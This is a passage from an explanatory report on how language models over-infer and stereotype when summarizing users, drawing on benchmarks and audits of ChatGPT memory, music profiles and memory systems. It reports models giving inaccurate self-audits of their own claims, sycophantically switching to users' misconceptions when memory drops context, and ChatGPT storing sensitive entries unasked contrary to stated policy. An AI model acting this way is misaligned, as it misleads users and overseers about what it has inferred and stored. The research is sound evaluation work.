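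The factual sentences in the résumé summaries were stable, but those in a summary of Sam may not be. A résumé supplies plenty of facts, and Nghiem and colleagues told the models to avoid unsupported qualifications and sensitive attributes and to call every applicant "they". A summarizer given only three choices and a looser prompt has more gaps to fill. An earlier résumé study, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), found differences by race in the summaries of every model except Command-R, but almost none by gender.

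A swap test can also detect what a summary leaves out. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of real care records for 617 older people in London. Llama 3 summarized the two versions alike. Gemma used more words about physical health in its summaries for men (15,065) than in those for women (14,391), and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

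Rickman searched all the summaries for medical terms absent from the records and found only 18 cases in nearly 1.6 million opportunities, so the differences came mainly from omission. A claim audit would miss them, because the records fully support "health complications". It would also miss that Sam's first padded summary left out weightlifting, the one choice that didn't fit an older woman.

Before comparing summaries, Rickman also ran his sentiment measures on the original records and dropped one that scored the male and female versions differently. This precaution is worth copying because a biased measure would have made any summarizer look biased.

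### How often models over-infer

Sun and colleagues applied the four-way classification on a large scale with MirageBench, a benchmark published in August 2026. They assembled 150 fictional personas, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and gave the models only three remarks by each persona, which usually revealed an occupation and one or two hobbies. Fifty personas fit common stereotypes, 50 defy them, and 50 are neutral. The weightlifting kindergarten teacher, who is in the second group, also knits and bakes sourdough, and could easily have made Sam's three choices.

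Each of 12 models performed six tasks for every persona, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the persona's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted and labeled 143,616 claims. The table gives percentages of each model's claims. The last column uses the models' labels of their own answers.

| Model | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference, by the judge | Over-inference, by the model itself |
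|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
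| GPT-5.4-nano | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

The average rate was 41.6 percent, made up of 10.5 percent stereotype and 31.1 percent fabrication. Newer and larger models generally fabricated less but didn't stereotype less, so a developer who upgrades may still get as many stereotyped guesses, such as "older women". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the lowest total rate but stereotyped more often than GPT-4o mini.

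The task mattered more than the model.

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a recommendation letter | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

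A model can choose a gift based on what the user has said, such as climbing chalk for a climber. When asked to describe the user's home, which it knows nothing about, it guesses from their occupation, and this task produced the most stereotypes. Recommendation letters need achievements, which three casual remarks rarely contain, so the models invented them.

The rate of unsupported claims was 44.8 percent for stereotypical personas and 37.0 percent for counter-stereotypical ones, and it was higher for stereotypical personas in all 12 models. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the lower rate doesn't show that models described counter-stereotypical personas more accurately. The models never received the full profiles, so the difference must come from the remarks. When a persona mentions both a knitted scarf and a 500-pound deadlift, a model probably has no obvious type of person to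 describe. The rate for neutral personas was 43.9 percent, close to that for stereotypical ones, which suggests that models guess freely unless the remarks conflict with a stereotype.

### How far to trust the judge

One human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge chose the same class for 89.8 percent of the claims, and agreed on whether a claim was over-inference for 95.0 percent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.863 for the four classes and 0.900 for the two-way decision. These values are high, but labels from a single annotator can't show how much people would disagree with each other.

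The errors were lopsided. The sample contained 100 claims from each of the judge's classes. The annotator rejected 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable, and accepted 6 of the 100 that it had called stereotypes. All 100 of the judge's fabricated claims were over-inference to the annotator too, and none of the grounded ones were. Applying these proportions to the average shares in the full data gives

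$$0.14 \times 32.5 + 0.94 \times 10.5 + 1.00 \times 31.1 \approx 45.5,$$

where 32.5 is the percentage of claims that the judge called reasonable. By the annotator's standards, then, the average rate would be around 45 percent and not 41.6, give or take about 2 points for the size of the sample. The published rates may be slightly too low.

Anyone who audits summaries with a model can make a similar correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that dates from 1978:

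$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{f - a}{c - a}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of all claims that the judge flags, $c$ the share of over-inferences it catches, and $a$ the share of supported claims it flags by mistake. A person has to label some claims to estimate $c$ and $a$. If the judge flags 30 percent of claims, catches 70 percent of over-inferences and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported claims, the corrected rate is 0.25/0.65, or 38 percent. The labeled sample needs to be reasonably large and to resemble the summaries being audited. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate can be unstable when the sample is small.

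Two weaknesses remain in MirageBench's judging. The judge received each persona's full profile to flag contradictions, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out that this influenced some borderline labels. It probably doesn't explain the gap between persona groups, because a judge that was lenient toward true guesses would have lowered the rate for stereotypical personas, and theirs was the highest. Also, Claude Opus 4.7 judged its own predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which came second best, and no second judge checked the ranking.

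### Asking a model to audit itself

Auditing would take less work if the summarizer could check its own claims. After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to extract the claims from its answer and sort them into the same four classes.

The self-reported rates would mislead anyone who used them to choose a model. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate of over-inference, 13.0 percent, but the highest rate according to the judge. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the self-reported rates and the judge's was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Sun and colleagues call this a "Self-Monitoring Inversion" and suggest that some models apply the labels more strictly than others.

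The inversion is less certain than its name implies. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. Much of the effect also comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the weakest models in the group, and the correlation among the other ten is only −0.33. The safer conclusion is that a low self-reported rate is no evidence that a model over-infers less than another.

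Self-audits were more useful within a single model. For each model, Sun and colleagues tested how well its self-reported rate identified the answers that the judge rated worse than that model's median. The AUC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and nine models scored 0.74 or more. A developer could use self-audits from one of these nine models to decide which outputs a person should review first.

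The test doesn't show whether the model could find the bad line within a summary, because it ranked whole answers, not claims. It also pooled all six tasks, so a model could do fairly well by reporting more guessing whenever it had described somebody's home, without recognizing any particular guess. The self-audit and the judge didn't count the same claims either. GPT-5.5 extracted about 34 from an average answer of its own, while the judge found 12.

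### Guesses that pile up in memory

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on stored memory. Each model started with a persona's three facts and then updated a structured memory through eight rounds of conversation. By the last round, GPT-5.5's memory held an average of 125 inferred attributes, up from 18.5 after the first. Claude Opus 4.6's memory reached 104.5, and GPT-5.4-nano's barely grew, from 14.5 to 15.

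These totals may not be typical, since the pilot had only two personas. The memory template included fields for demographics, personality traits and predictions, which encourage guesses, and the models were prompted to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Each round brought new information, so some growth was legitimate, and the counts don't separate reasonable inferences from unsupported ones.

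The differences between models are more informative, since all the models had the same prompt. The five that accumulated entries fastest removed 0.4 to 5 percent of them per round. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70 and 82 percent respectively, in effect rewriting the memory each time. That keeps a profile short, but it could delete what the user said along with the guesses.

The prompt allowed the models to delete contradicted entries, but Sun and colleagues found no case where a model dropped an inference because of what the user said later. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7. That remark should have cast doubt on the entry, even if it arguably didn't contradict it directly, since the user might have been to cities for work. The evidence against wrong guesses about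 real people will often be indirect like this, and a rule that deletes only directly contradicted entries will leave those guesses in place.

### From imagined apartments to preference summaries

MirageBench's 41.6 percent fabrication rate is a poor estimate of how much of a preference summary is unsupported. Most of the benchmark's tasks invite invention, and some require it, whereas a summarizer that records how Sam likes answers written doesn't need to invent details such as Sam's apartment. The judge's rules also raise the rate. When a user asks for a weekend itinerary, "is planning a weekend trip" counts as fabricated unless one of the three facts mentions a trip. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks.

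In a task closer to summarizing, the researchers asked each model to list what it could reasonably infer from the three facts, mark each claim as stated or inferred, and explain its reasoning. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of these claims incorrect. Sun and colleagues compare this with the over-inference rates and conclude that models can identify unwarranted inferences but make them anyway when nobody is checking.

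That comparison mixes two measures. "Incorrect" and "over-inferred" are different labels in the judge's instructions, and "Sam is a woman" can be both over-inferred and correct. A list full of guesses that happen to be right or can't be checked could have a very low share of incorrect claims. Asking for reasons may well make models more careful, but the study would need to report the four-way labels for these lists to show by how much.

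Better evidence comes from descriptions of real people. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, had models write personas from three sets of records: activity on a large Korean online service, shopping behavior and web searches. Each persona had a short label, a few descriptions, and a list of the activities it was based on. A judge model scored, from 0 to 1, how directly those activities supported the label and each description.

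| Records | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 | Model trained for faithful personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean online service | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Shopping | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Web searches | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

These are average grades, so 0.61 doesn't mean that 39 percent of the claims were unsupported. GPT-5.1 was also the judge, so it graded its own personas. On a separate score for how well the listed activities fit the persona, both commercial models got at least 0.90 on all three sets. Like stereotypes, the personas fit the evidence but also went beyond it.

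In one example, an untrained model labelled a user a "Practical homemaker and household manager" based on searches about Costco, family outings, microwave cooking and simple repairs. "Homemaker" is a claim about the user's occupation, but people with full-time jobs make these searches too. After training, the model called the same user a "Household shopper with frequent Costco use", which anyone could check against the searches.

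The most reassuring result comes from *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a benchmark of simulated participants in online discussions. One of its creators manually compared 50 model-written profiles, in five languages, with the user pages behind them and judged all 50 relevant and supported, apart from isolated factual slips. This one reader, who had helped build the benchmark, judged each profile as a whole, so the check may have missed problems in individual lines.

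The contrast with Choi and colleagues' personas probably comes from the kind of evidence. People often say who they are on a user page, and a model can repeat it. Searches, clicks and choices between two answers show what somebody did, so the model has to supply its own description of the person. The amount of evidence doesn't explain the contrast, since the users of the Korean service had nearly 300 recorded actions each.

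## What checks of real people's profiles have found

People tell chatbots who they are, and they also ask for things without saying why. The memory entries that ChatGPT has saved about real users therefore show what a widely used system writes when it could copy some claims from what users said and guess others.

### 2,050 entries from ChatGPT accounts

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants got copies of their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 entries about 65 of them, an average of about 32 each.

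To find out whether users had asked for each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found such words for 84 entries, or 4 percent, and concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96 percent unasked. But the search terms listed in the paper are all English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed half of the real requests, ChatGPT would still have saved more than 90 percent of the entries unasked.

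GPT-4o then judged how well each entry followed from the user's messages and from earlier memory entries.

| Judge's rating | Share of entries | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asked for help preparing for a job interview | Is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Asked for cheap meals that give more energy | Wants more energy through a better diet |
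| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | Asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file | The user's name |

The user who asked about Nirvana probably likes the band, but could have been making a playlist for someone else. "User asked for bands like Nirvana" would have been nearly as short and fully supported.

The last example may not be a guess, because the name could have been in the uploaded file, which the judge didn't receive. Dash and colleagues list missing files as one cause of low ratings, so the 4 percent probably overstates how much ChatGPT invented. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the judge 93.7 percent of the time.

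The study didn't measure stereotyping. The judge rated how strongly each inference was supported, not whether it came from evidence about the person or from what is typical of a group. If ChatGPT had inferred "woman" from Sam's knitting, the judge might have called the entry weakly supported, or logically inferred if GPT-4o makes the same association. The 14 percent could include many stereotyped guesses or none. Outsiders can't relabel the entries to find out, because the researchers promised not to release the donated data.

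### What "84 percent directly grounded" means

The study's headline figure is that 84 percent of the entries are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. This figure doesn't come from the judge. It comes from a measure of word overlap between an entry $m$ and a comparison text $C$:

$$\text{overlap}(m,C) = \frac{\text{number of words in } m \text{ that also appear in } C}{\text{number of words in } m}.$$

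An average of this measure is a share of words, not a share of entries. It also depends heavily on the comparison text.

| Comparison text | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| The same, plus the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus entries saved earlier in that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus entries saved in the user's other conversations | 84% |

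Only the first two rows compare an entry with the user's own words alone. The rise from 63 to 84 percent comes from adding text that ChatGPT wrote to the comparison.

The entry "User likes Nirvana" shares one of its three words with the request "Give me bands like Nirvana". If ChatGPT had already saved "User likes jazz", all three words would appear in either the request or that earlier entry, although the user had revealed nothing more about Nirvana. Entries tend to start with "User" and reuse the same few verbs, so stock phrasing probably explains part of the rise in overlap.

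The same measure can make one guess appear to support the next. Suppose a system has saved "Sam is a woman who knits" and then adds "Sam is a woman who bakes". Five of the six words in the new entry appear in the old one, so the overlap is 83 percent, even though Sam has never mentioned a gender. Dash and colleagues point out that earlier entries may influence later ones, but they present the 84 percent as a sign that the memory is faithful.

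The judge also received earlier entries, but this seems to have mattered less. Its average rating was 4.11 out of 5 when it read only the conversation and 4.25 when it also read all the earlier entries. Most entries therefore have support in what users wrote. Guesses are more likely to be among the few poorly supported entries, and even a small rise in the ratings could hide some of them.

### Sensitive entries and OpenAI's policy

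The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. GPT-4o found such data in 7 percent of the entries, and 54 percent of participants had at least one such entry. Health was the most common category. These labels are less reliable than the ratings of support, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time in a sample of 100 entries.

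In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it would steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) dates this statement to February 2024. In its memory FAQ, OpenAI still said in January 2026 that it had trained ChatGPT to behave this way.

The donated entries don't fit that description well. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained special-category data, but only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. Even if all 84 contained special-category data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 such entries unasked. Errors in the labels or in the search for requests could change that number, and OpenAI may not count everything in the legal categories as sensitive.

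OpenAI has since removed the old assurance from its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. It now warns there that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT" and suggests a temporary chat without personalization for anything the user wants to keep out. However, the old assurance still appears on another OpenAI help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

The new wording covers what users share, such as a diagnosis, but a guess can be sensitive too. If a user asked about miso soup and the model wrote "User is Asian" in the profile, that entry would be special-category data even though the user never mentioned their ethnicity. Dash and colleagues didn't report how many of the special-category entries were inferences.

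The product has also changed since people donated these entries. OpenAI now calls the list of separate entries "legacy" and offers an "improved" memory that continually updates a broader summary. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Khemani said that the profile page added to ChatGPT in June 2026 shows users a model-written summary of an underlying profile, which is itself a model-written summary of their conversations. A guess in the underlying profile might therefore be missing from the text that the user can check. The audit of saved entries can't show how often either summary contains guesses.

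### A larger but rougher check

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analyzed 12,112 entries from 766 users, again from donated histories, and used GPT-5 to label them. Only 0.6 percent showed any sign that the user had asked for them, compared with 4 percent in the smaller study. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working.

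One of the labels was whether the user had directly stated the content of an entry or ChatGPT had inferred it. The post doesn't include that split, which would be very useful here. Garimella also looked for contradictions among each user's entries, but the post doesn't include those results.

The post classed 84 entries, or 0.7 percent, as highly sensitive, on subjects such as addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. This category is narrower than the GDPR's, so the figure is consistent with the 7 percent.

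Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and cost less than $10, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. Apart from some spot checks, the post doesn't compare GPT-5's labels with a person's.

One of the entries records a user's belief that they may have antisocial personality disorder. If ChatGPT had shortened this to "has antisocial personality disorder", it could have treated the user's suspicion as a diagnosis in a later answer.

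### Listeners who rated their own profiles

In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer whether the profiles written about them were right. Neither ChatGPT audit included this check.

The researchers took each person's 15 top tracks from the last 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a short profile from each list, using details such as genre, country and number of plays. Each participant then rated 17 profiles from 1 to 7 for how well they matched their taste, without being told which was which. Twelve were their own and five were other people's. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers measured

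$$\delta = \text{rating of own profile} - \text{median rating of the five others}.$$

People generally rated their own profiles higher than the others. Ratings also varied by model, and Llama's profiles were rated highest. The time period made no clear difference.

The profiles described some people better than others. People with narrow tastes rated their profiles higher than people with broad tastes did, perhaps because 15 tracks can cover a narrow taste more fully. Older listeners also gave higher ratings than younger ones. Women gave slightly lower ratings than men, by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

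Profiles based on more rap received lower ratings with all three models, and profiles based on more metal received higher ones. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's long-term taste, breadth of taste and age to check whether the differences simply reflected who listens to each genre.

This difference in quality between groups of listeners is real, but it doesn't show that the models stereotyped rap fans. Sguerra and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the track information they received caused it. They suspect the models contributed, because the three responded differently to the same information about, for example, Belgian music. But all three did worse with rap, which poor track information would explain just as well as a bias in the models.

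Participants described errors like the Nirvana entry. One complained that the profiles featured genres they didn't care about, because they had streamed a single track or artist a lot, and left out genres they loved but rarely played. Others found tracks that didn't exist.

A profile can get a high rating even if the evidence doesn't support every claim in it. One participant had played a track called "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)" eight times. Gemini wrote that this person seemed to use music for relaxation or background, and the participant gave the profile a 7. The claim may well be true, but the participant could also have played the track for a dog. The rating was for the whole profile, so we can't tell from it whether this claim was right.

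The ratings were also only weakly related to how well the profiles predicted what people listened to. A service that chose the profiles that predicted best could therefore end up with descriptions in which users don't recognize themselves.

### Corrections that don't reach the memory

A profile can also mislead when the system leaves something out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recalling Too Well* through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

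The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. Commercial memory systems extracted short entries from these conversations, and a model then answered a related multiple-choice question with the entries in its prompt. Among the questions the model had answered correctly without any context, the researchers measured the percentage on which it switched to the answer the misconception favored. The table gives this percentage for GPT-5.2.

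| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Entries from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Entries from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Entries from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

These conversations were designed to contain misconceptions, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get worse answers. Comparing the rows is more informative, because the original conversation was the same in each.

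Mem0 mostly recorded what the user had said and dropped the assistant's replies. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate with Mem0 was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7 percent) or challenged it (42.1 percent). When the user then accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9 percent.

Bensal and colleagues blame compression that loses context, though their tests suggest that length isn't the problem. When they replaced Mem0's entries with prose summaries of about the same length that recorded who had said what, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent. Making the summaries longer or shorter had no consistent effect.

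In a cruder fix, the researchers labeled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would record them too. Sycophancy fell to 20.3 percent, but Mem0 typically wrongly recorded the assistant's views as the user's beliefs.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly found that adding the memory system Mem0 raised GPT-4o mini's sycophancy on factual questions to 47.3 percent, from 37.0 percent with the full conversation. Memory systems did improve results in some other settings.

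These studies concern users' mistaken beliefs, not guesses about who users are, but dropped context could also lead to a stereotyped guess about Sam. Suppose Sam had written, "My grandmother wants a knitting pattern, and I've never knitted anything." An entry that reads "Sam is interested in knitting" leaves out Sam's remark about never having knitted, which should have prevented the guess.

### When users supply the prejudice

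Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, studied what happens when biased remarks stay in memory. They simulated 100 exchanges between a user and a model. In up to 30 percent of the exchanges, another model rewrote the user's message to include a prejudice, such as blaming a setback on a demographic group.

Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the model to score people in invented scenarios on matters such as salary or trustworthiness. The people differed only in their group. The measure of bias was the spread of the groups' average scores:

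$$\text{GBV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{s}_k - \bar{s})^2},$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score for group $k$, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\bar{s}$ is the average across groups. If one group averages 50 and another 60, the value is 5.

When 30 percent of messages contained prejudice, DeepSeek-V3.1's value rose by 5.65 over 80 exchanges with Mem0, but by 1.72 with a memory system called Letta. Claude Haiku 3's value rose by between 0.23 and 2.43, depending on the memory system. Prejudice about one trait, such as income, also tended to increase bias about others, such as race. This happened in 70 percent of combinations, but the researchers counted any increase, however small, and about half would show one by chance.

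The study shows that remarks in memory can influence decisions about unrelated things. It doesn't show that a model's guess about Sam would grow stronger over time, because the prejudices in the study came from the user and were about other people.

Ma and colleagues reduced the increases in bias by having a separate model attach a warning to biased memories. With DeepSeek-V3.1 writing the warnings, the increases were 43 to 55 percent smaller. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, some increases were larger than with no warnings. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model adds the warning before a memory is stored or when it is retrieved.

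### Why the rates are lower than in constructed tests

The judge rated 9 percent of the donated ChatGPT entries as weakly supported or unsupported. If every logical inference also counted as a guess, the share would rise to 23 percent, still well below the 41.6 percent of MirageBench claims that went beyond the evidence.

ChatGPT had much more evidence than the models in MirageBench, which were given three remarks by each persona. The conversations in which ChatGPT saved something contained about 22 user messages each. Somebody who has sent 22 messages has probably said a few things worth saving, so there is less need to guess.

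The tasks also differed. ChatGPT could save nothing, and it saved an entry after only about 9 percent of the messages in those conversations, while a model told to describe a stranger's apartment has to write something. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap, since MirageBench's own rate also varied widely from task to task.

The definitions also differ, and not always in ChatGPT's favor. Sun and colleagues would probably accept "User likes Nirvana" as a reasonable inference, whereas Dash and colleagues put it in the weakly supported group. But the ChatGPT judge rated whole entries, so an entry that correctly recorded a job interview and added a guessed age could still have passed as a paraphrase. MirageBench's judge would have labeled the age separately. The ChatGPT judge could also use earlier entries as support.

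A summary of Sam's three choices would be based on little evidence, as in MirageBench, but would attempt a more modest task, as ChatGPT's memory does, so neither rate is a good estimate for it. Even a low rate can leave errors in most people's profiles. At 9 percent, a person with 32 entries would have about three poorly supported ones, and each could affect answers until somebody removes it.

Neither ChatGPT audit checked entries claim by claim, so they can't show how many of those are stereotypes.

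## Limiting what a summary may say

Correcting a summary doesn't change the answers it has already influenced. A developer can act earlier by limiting what the summarizer may write and what the system may store. Researchers have tested some of these limits on memories of ordinary events or on tasks such as shopping, but none of the experiments below measured whether a limit reduces stereotyped claims about users. Neplenbroek and colleagues did test a remedy for stereotyped guesses, steering a model's activations, but it mostly failed for users who hadn't said who they were.

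### Describing the answers, not the person

A developer first has to decide what the summary should cover. One option is to allow lines about how the person likes answers written and forbid lines about who the person is. Under that rule, the summary could include "likes brief answers" but not "is an older woman".

*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a related rule in a memory system called Tenure, which stores a belief only if the model can fill in a field explaining how the belief should shape later answers. This would keep out irrelevant details about Sam. It wouldn't reliably keep out stereotypes, because a model could justify storing "has grandchildren" by writing "suggest gentle exercises" in the field, and the answering model would then receive the guess as an instruction.

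Models also don't always follow such rules. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked, yet the donated accounts probably contained dozens that users hadn't asked it to save. A program that searches each line for gendered pronouns and for words such as "woman", "Asian" and "retired" is more dependable, but it catches only the words on its list.

Even with the list, a summarizer can use *proxies*, which are words or facts that convey a group without naming it. "Enjoys feminine crafts" contains no forbidden noun, but an answering model could treat Sam as a woman just as readily. If the developer adds "feminine" to the list, the next summary might contain "delicate crafts".

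The hardest proxies to deal with are true statements about the user, such as "asked about a knitting pattern." In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, hobbies, clubs and jobs were enough to change the neighborhoods that chatbots recommended to Black users. If a summary can't say "woman" but can mention knitting, the answering model may still guess that Sam is a woman. The ban is an improvement, because the system doesn't store the guess as a fact and Sam's other requests can count against it, but the guess could still affect the weightlifting plan.

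Deleting every hobby from the profile would protect the plan better, but Sam would have to explain the knitting again each time. As a compromise, the system can limit where it uses each line of it. In *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, each record has a scope, which is where its claim applies. If the scope of the knitting line is "crafts", the system can leave that line out when Sam asks about weights.

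A strict ban also removes details that users want the system to remember. If Sam had written "I'm 68, and my doctor told me to start lifting", deleting the age could make the plan less safe. The ban therefore makes more sense for identity details that the model infers than for those that users state.

A developer can also detect proxies by swapping knitting for woodworking in the user's preferences and running the whole system on both versions. If the weightlifting plans still differ, something in the summary reveals the craft or a guess based on it, which a search for forbidden words can't show.

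### A source and a status for every line

If a line passes the first rule, the system should record where it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on tracing how AI agents reach their outputs, recommends storing the following details with each memory. The right-hand column applies them to one of Sam's preferences.

| Field | Entry for "prefers metric units" |
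|---|---|
| Source type | A choice between two answers |
| Time | The date of the choice |
| Author | The summarizer model |
| Supporting evidence | The bread recipe comparison |
| Transformation | Generalized from one recipe to units in general |
| Confidence | Low, since there is only one choice |
| Update history | No changes |

The transformation field is the most useful one for finding stereotypes. The line "Is a woman" can have a genuine pointer, because Sam did ask about knitting, so a system that requires only a pointer would accept it. An accurate entry in the transformation field would read "assumed because most knitters are women", and a reviewer could then reject the line. For the same reason, a developer who uses the status "inferred from named evidence" has to define it to exclude conclusions about Sam that depend on what is typical of a group.

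The entry may not be accurate, however. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software logs automatically, links that a person or model judges afterward, and links that the agent itself reports. They consider self-reports the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or one that doesn't support the claim. An automatic log is more reliable, but it can only show that the summarizer received the knitting request.

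Even a complete causal record wouldn't show whether a claim in the profile is justified. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. The knitting request may well have caused the model to write "is a woman", but it doesn't justify that claim.

Records of this kind make it easier to remove guesses that were based on a mistake. If the system derived "has grandchildren" from "older" and "woman", and Sam then writes "I'm a man", it can find and remove "has grandchildren" too. Without the link, that guess would remain as an apparently independent fact. The memory systems in the review aren't close to this yet. The reviewers rated all of them as keeping at least partial records of what they wrote and retrieved, but none as having full support for handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence.

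Researchers have proposed several ways to assign a status. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates facts that a model extracts from a user's messages from attributes that it derives with outside knowledge, including patterns in the population. A prompt in *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for long conversations, sorts statements from "tentative guesses" with three tests:

- Did the user say this in words?
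- Is it a concrete action, object or feeling, and not a personality trait or hidden cause?
- Would ten people who read the message all agree on the fact?

Checking a summary against the user's own words would correctly mark "is a woman" as a guess, but checking whether readers agree might not, since ten readers could share the same stereotype about knitting. A developer should therefore give the user's own words priority over agreement among readers.

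### Checking a line against the history

A record helps only if something checks it. The most thorough study of such checks is *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026), which introduces an auditing framework called DerivAudit. Liu and Zhao tested whether the earlier conversation supported each of 400 unedited memory entries that models had written from two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem.

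They split every entry into *obligations*, meaning all the facts, links and qualifications that have to hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, of the job, and of the job being the reason for the move. If $O(m)$ is the set of obligations in memory $m$, and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$m \text{ is supported by } E \iff \text{every } o \in O(m) \text{ is supported by } E.$$

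A model labeled each obligation in two separate runs. When the labels differed, a third run settled the disagreement without being told which run had produced which label. People reviewed a sample and agreed with 96 percent of the labels.

The auditors judged each entry twice. The first time, they used only the passages that the writing model had cited. The second time, they also used up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation, with a limit of 16 in total.

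| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Entries without enough support in their citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those entries that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All entries with support, citations only | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All entries with support, wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

A developer who deleted every entry with inadequate citations would therefore delete many true ones. After the wider search, 17 to 21 percent of entries still lacked support. The search may have missed support for some of these, and Liu and Zhao count entries as unresolved when the search reached its limit.

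The opposite error also occurred. In one conversation, Tim said that he was learning the violin. When asked elsewhere how long he had been playing the piano again, he said about four months. The stored memory was that he had been learning the violin for about four months. Its citations seemed to support this, and the mistake was clear only from the wider history.

A stereotype could easily lead a model to add a false link of this kind. Suppose Sam asks for a baby blanket pattern and later mentions a new baby in the family. A model might write "Sam is knitting for a new grandchild", but Sam could be the baby's father. This risk is plausible, but Liu and Zhao didn't test links that come from stereotypes.

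### How well the checks worked

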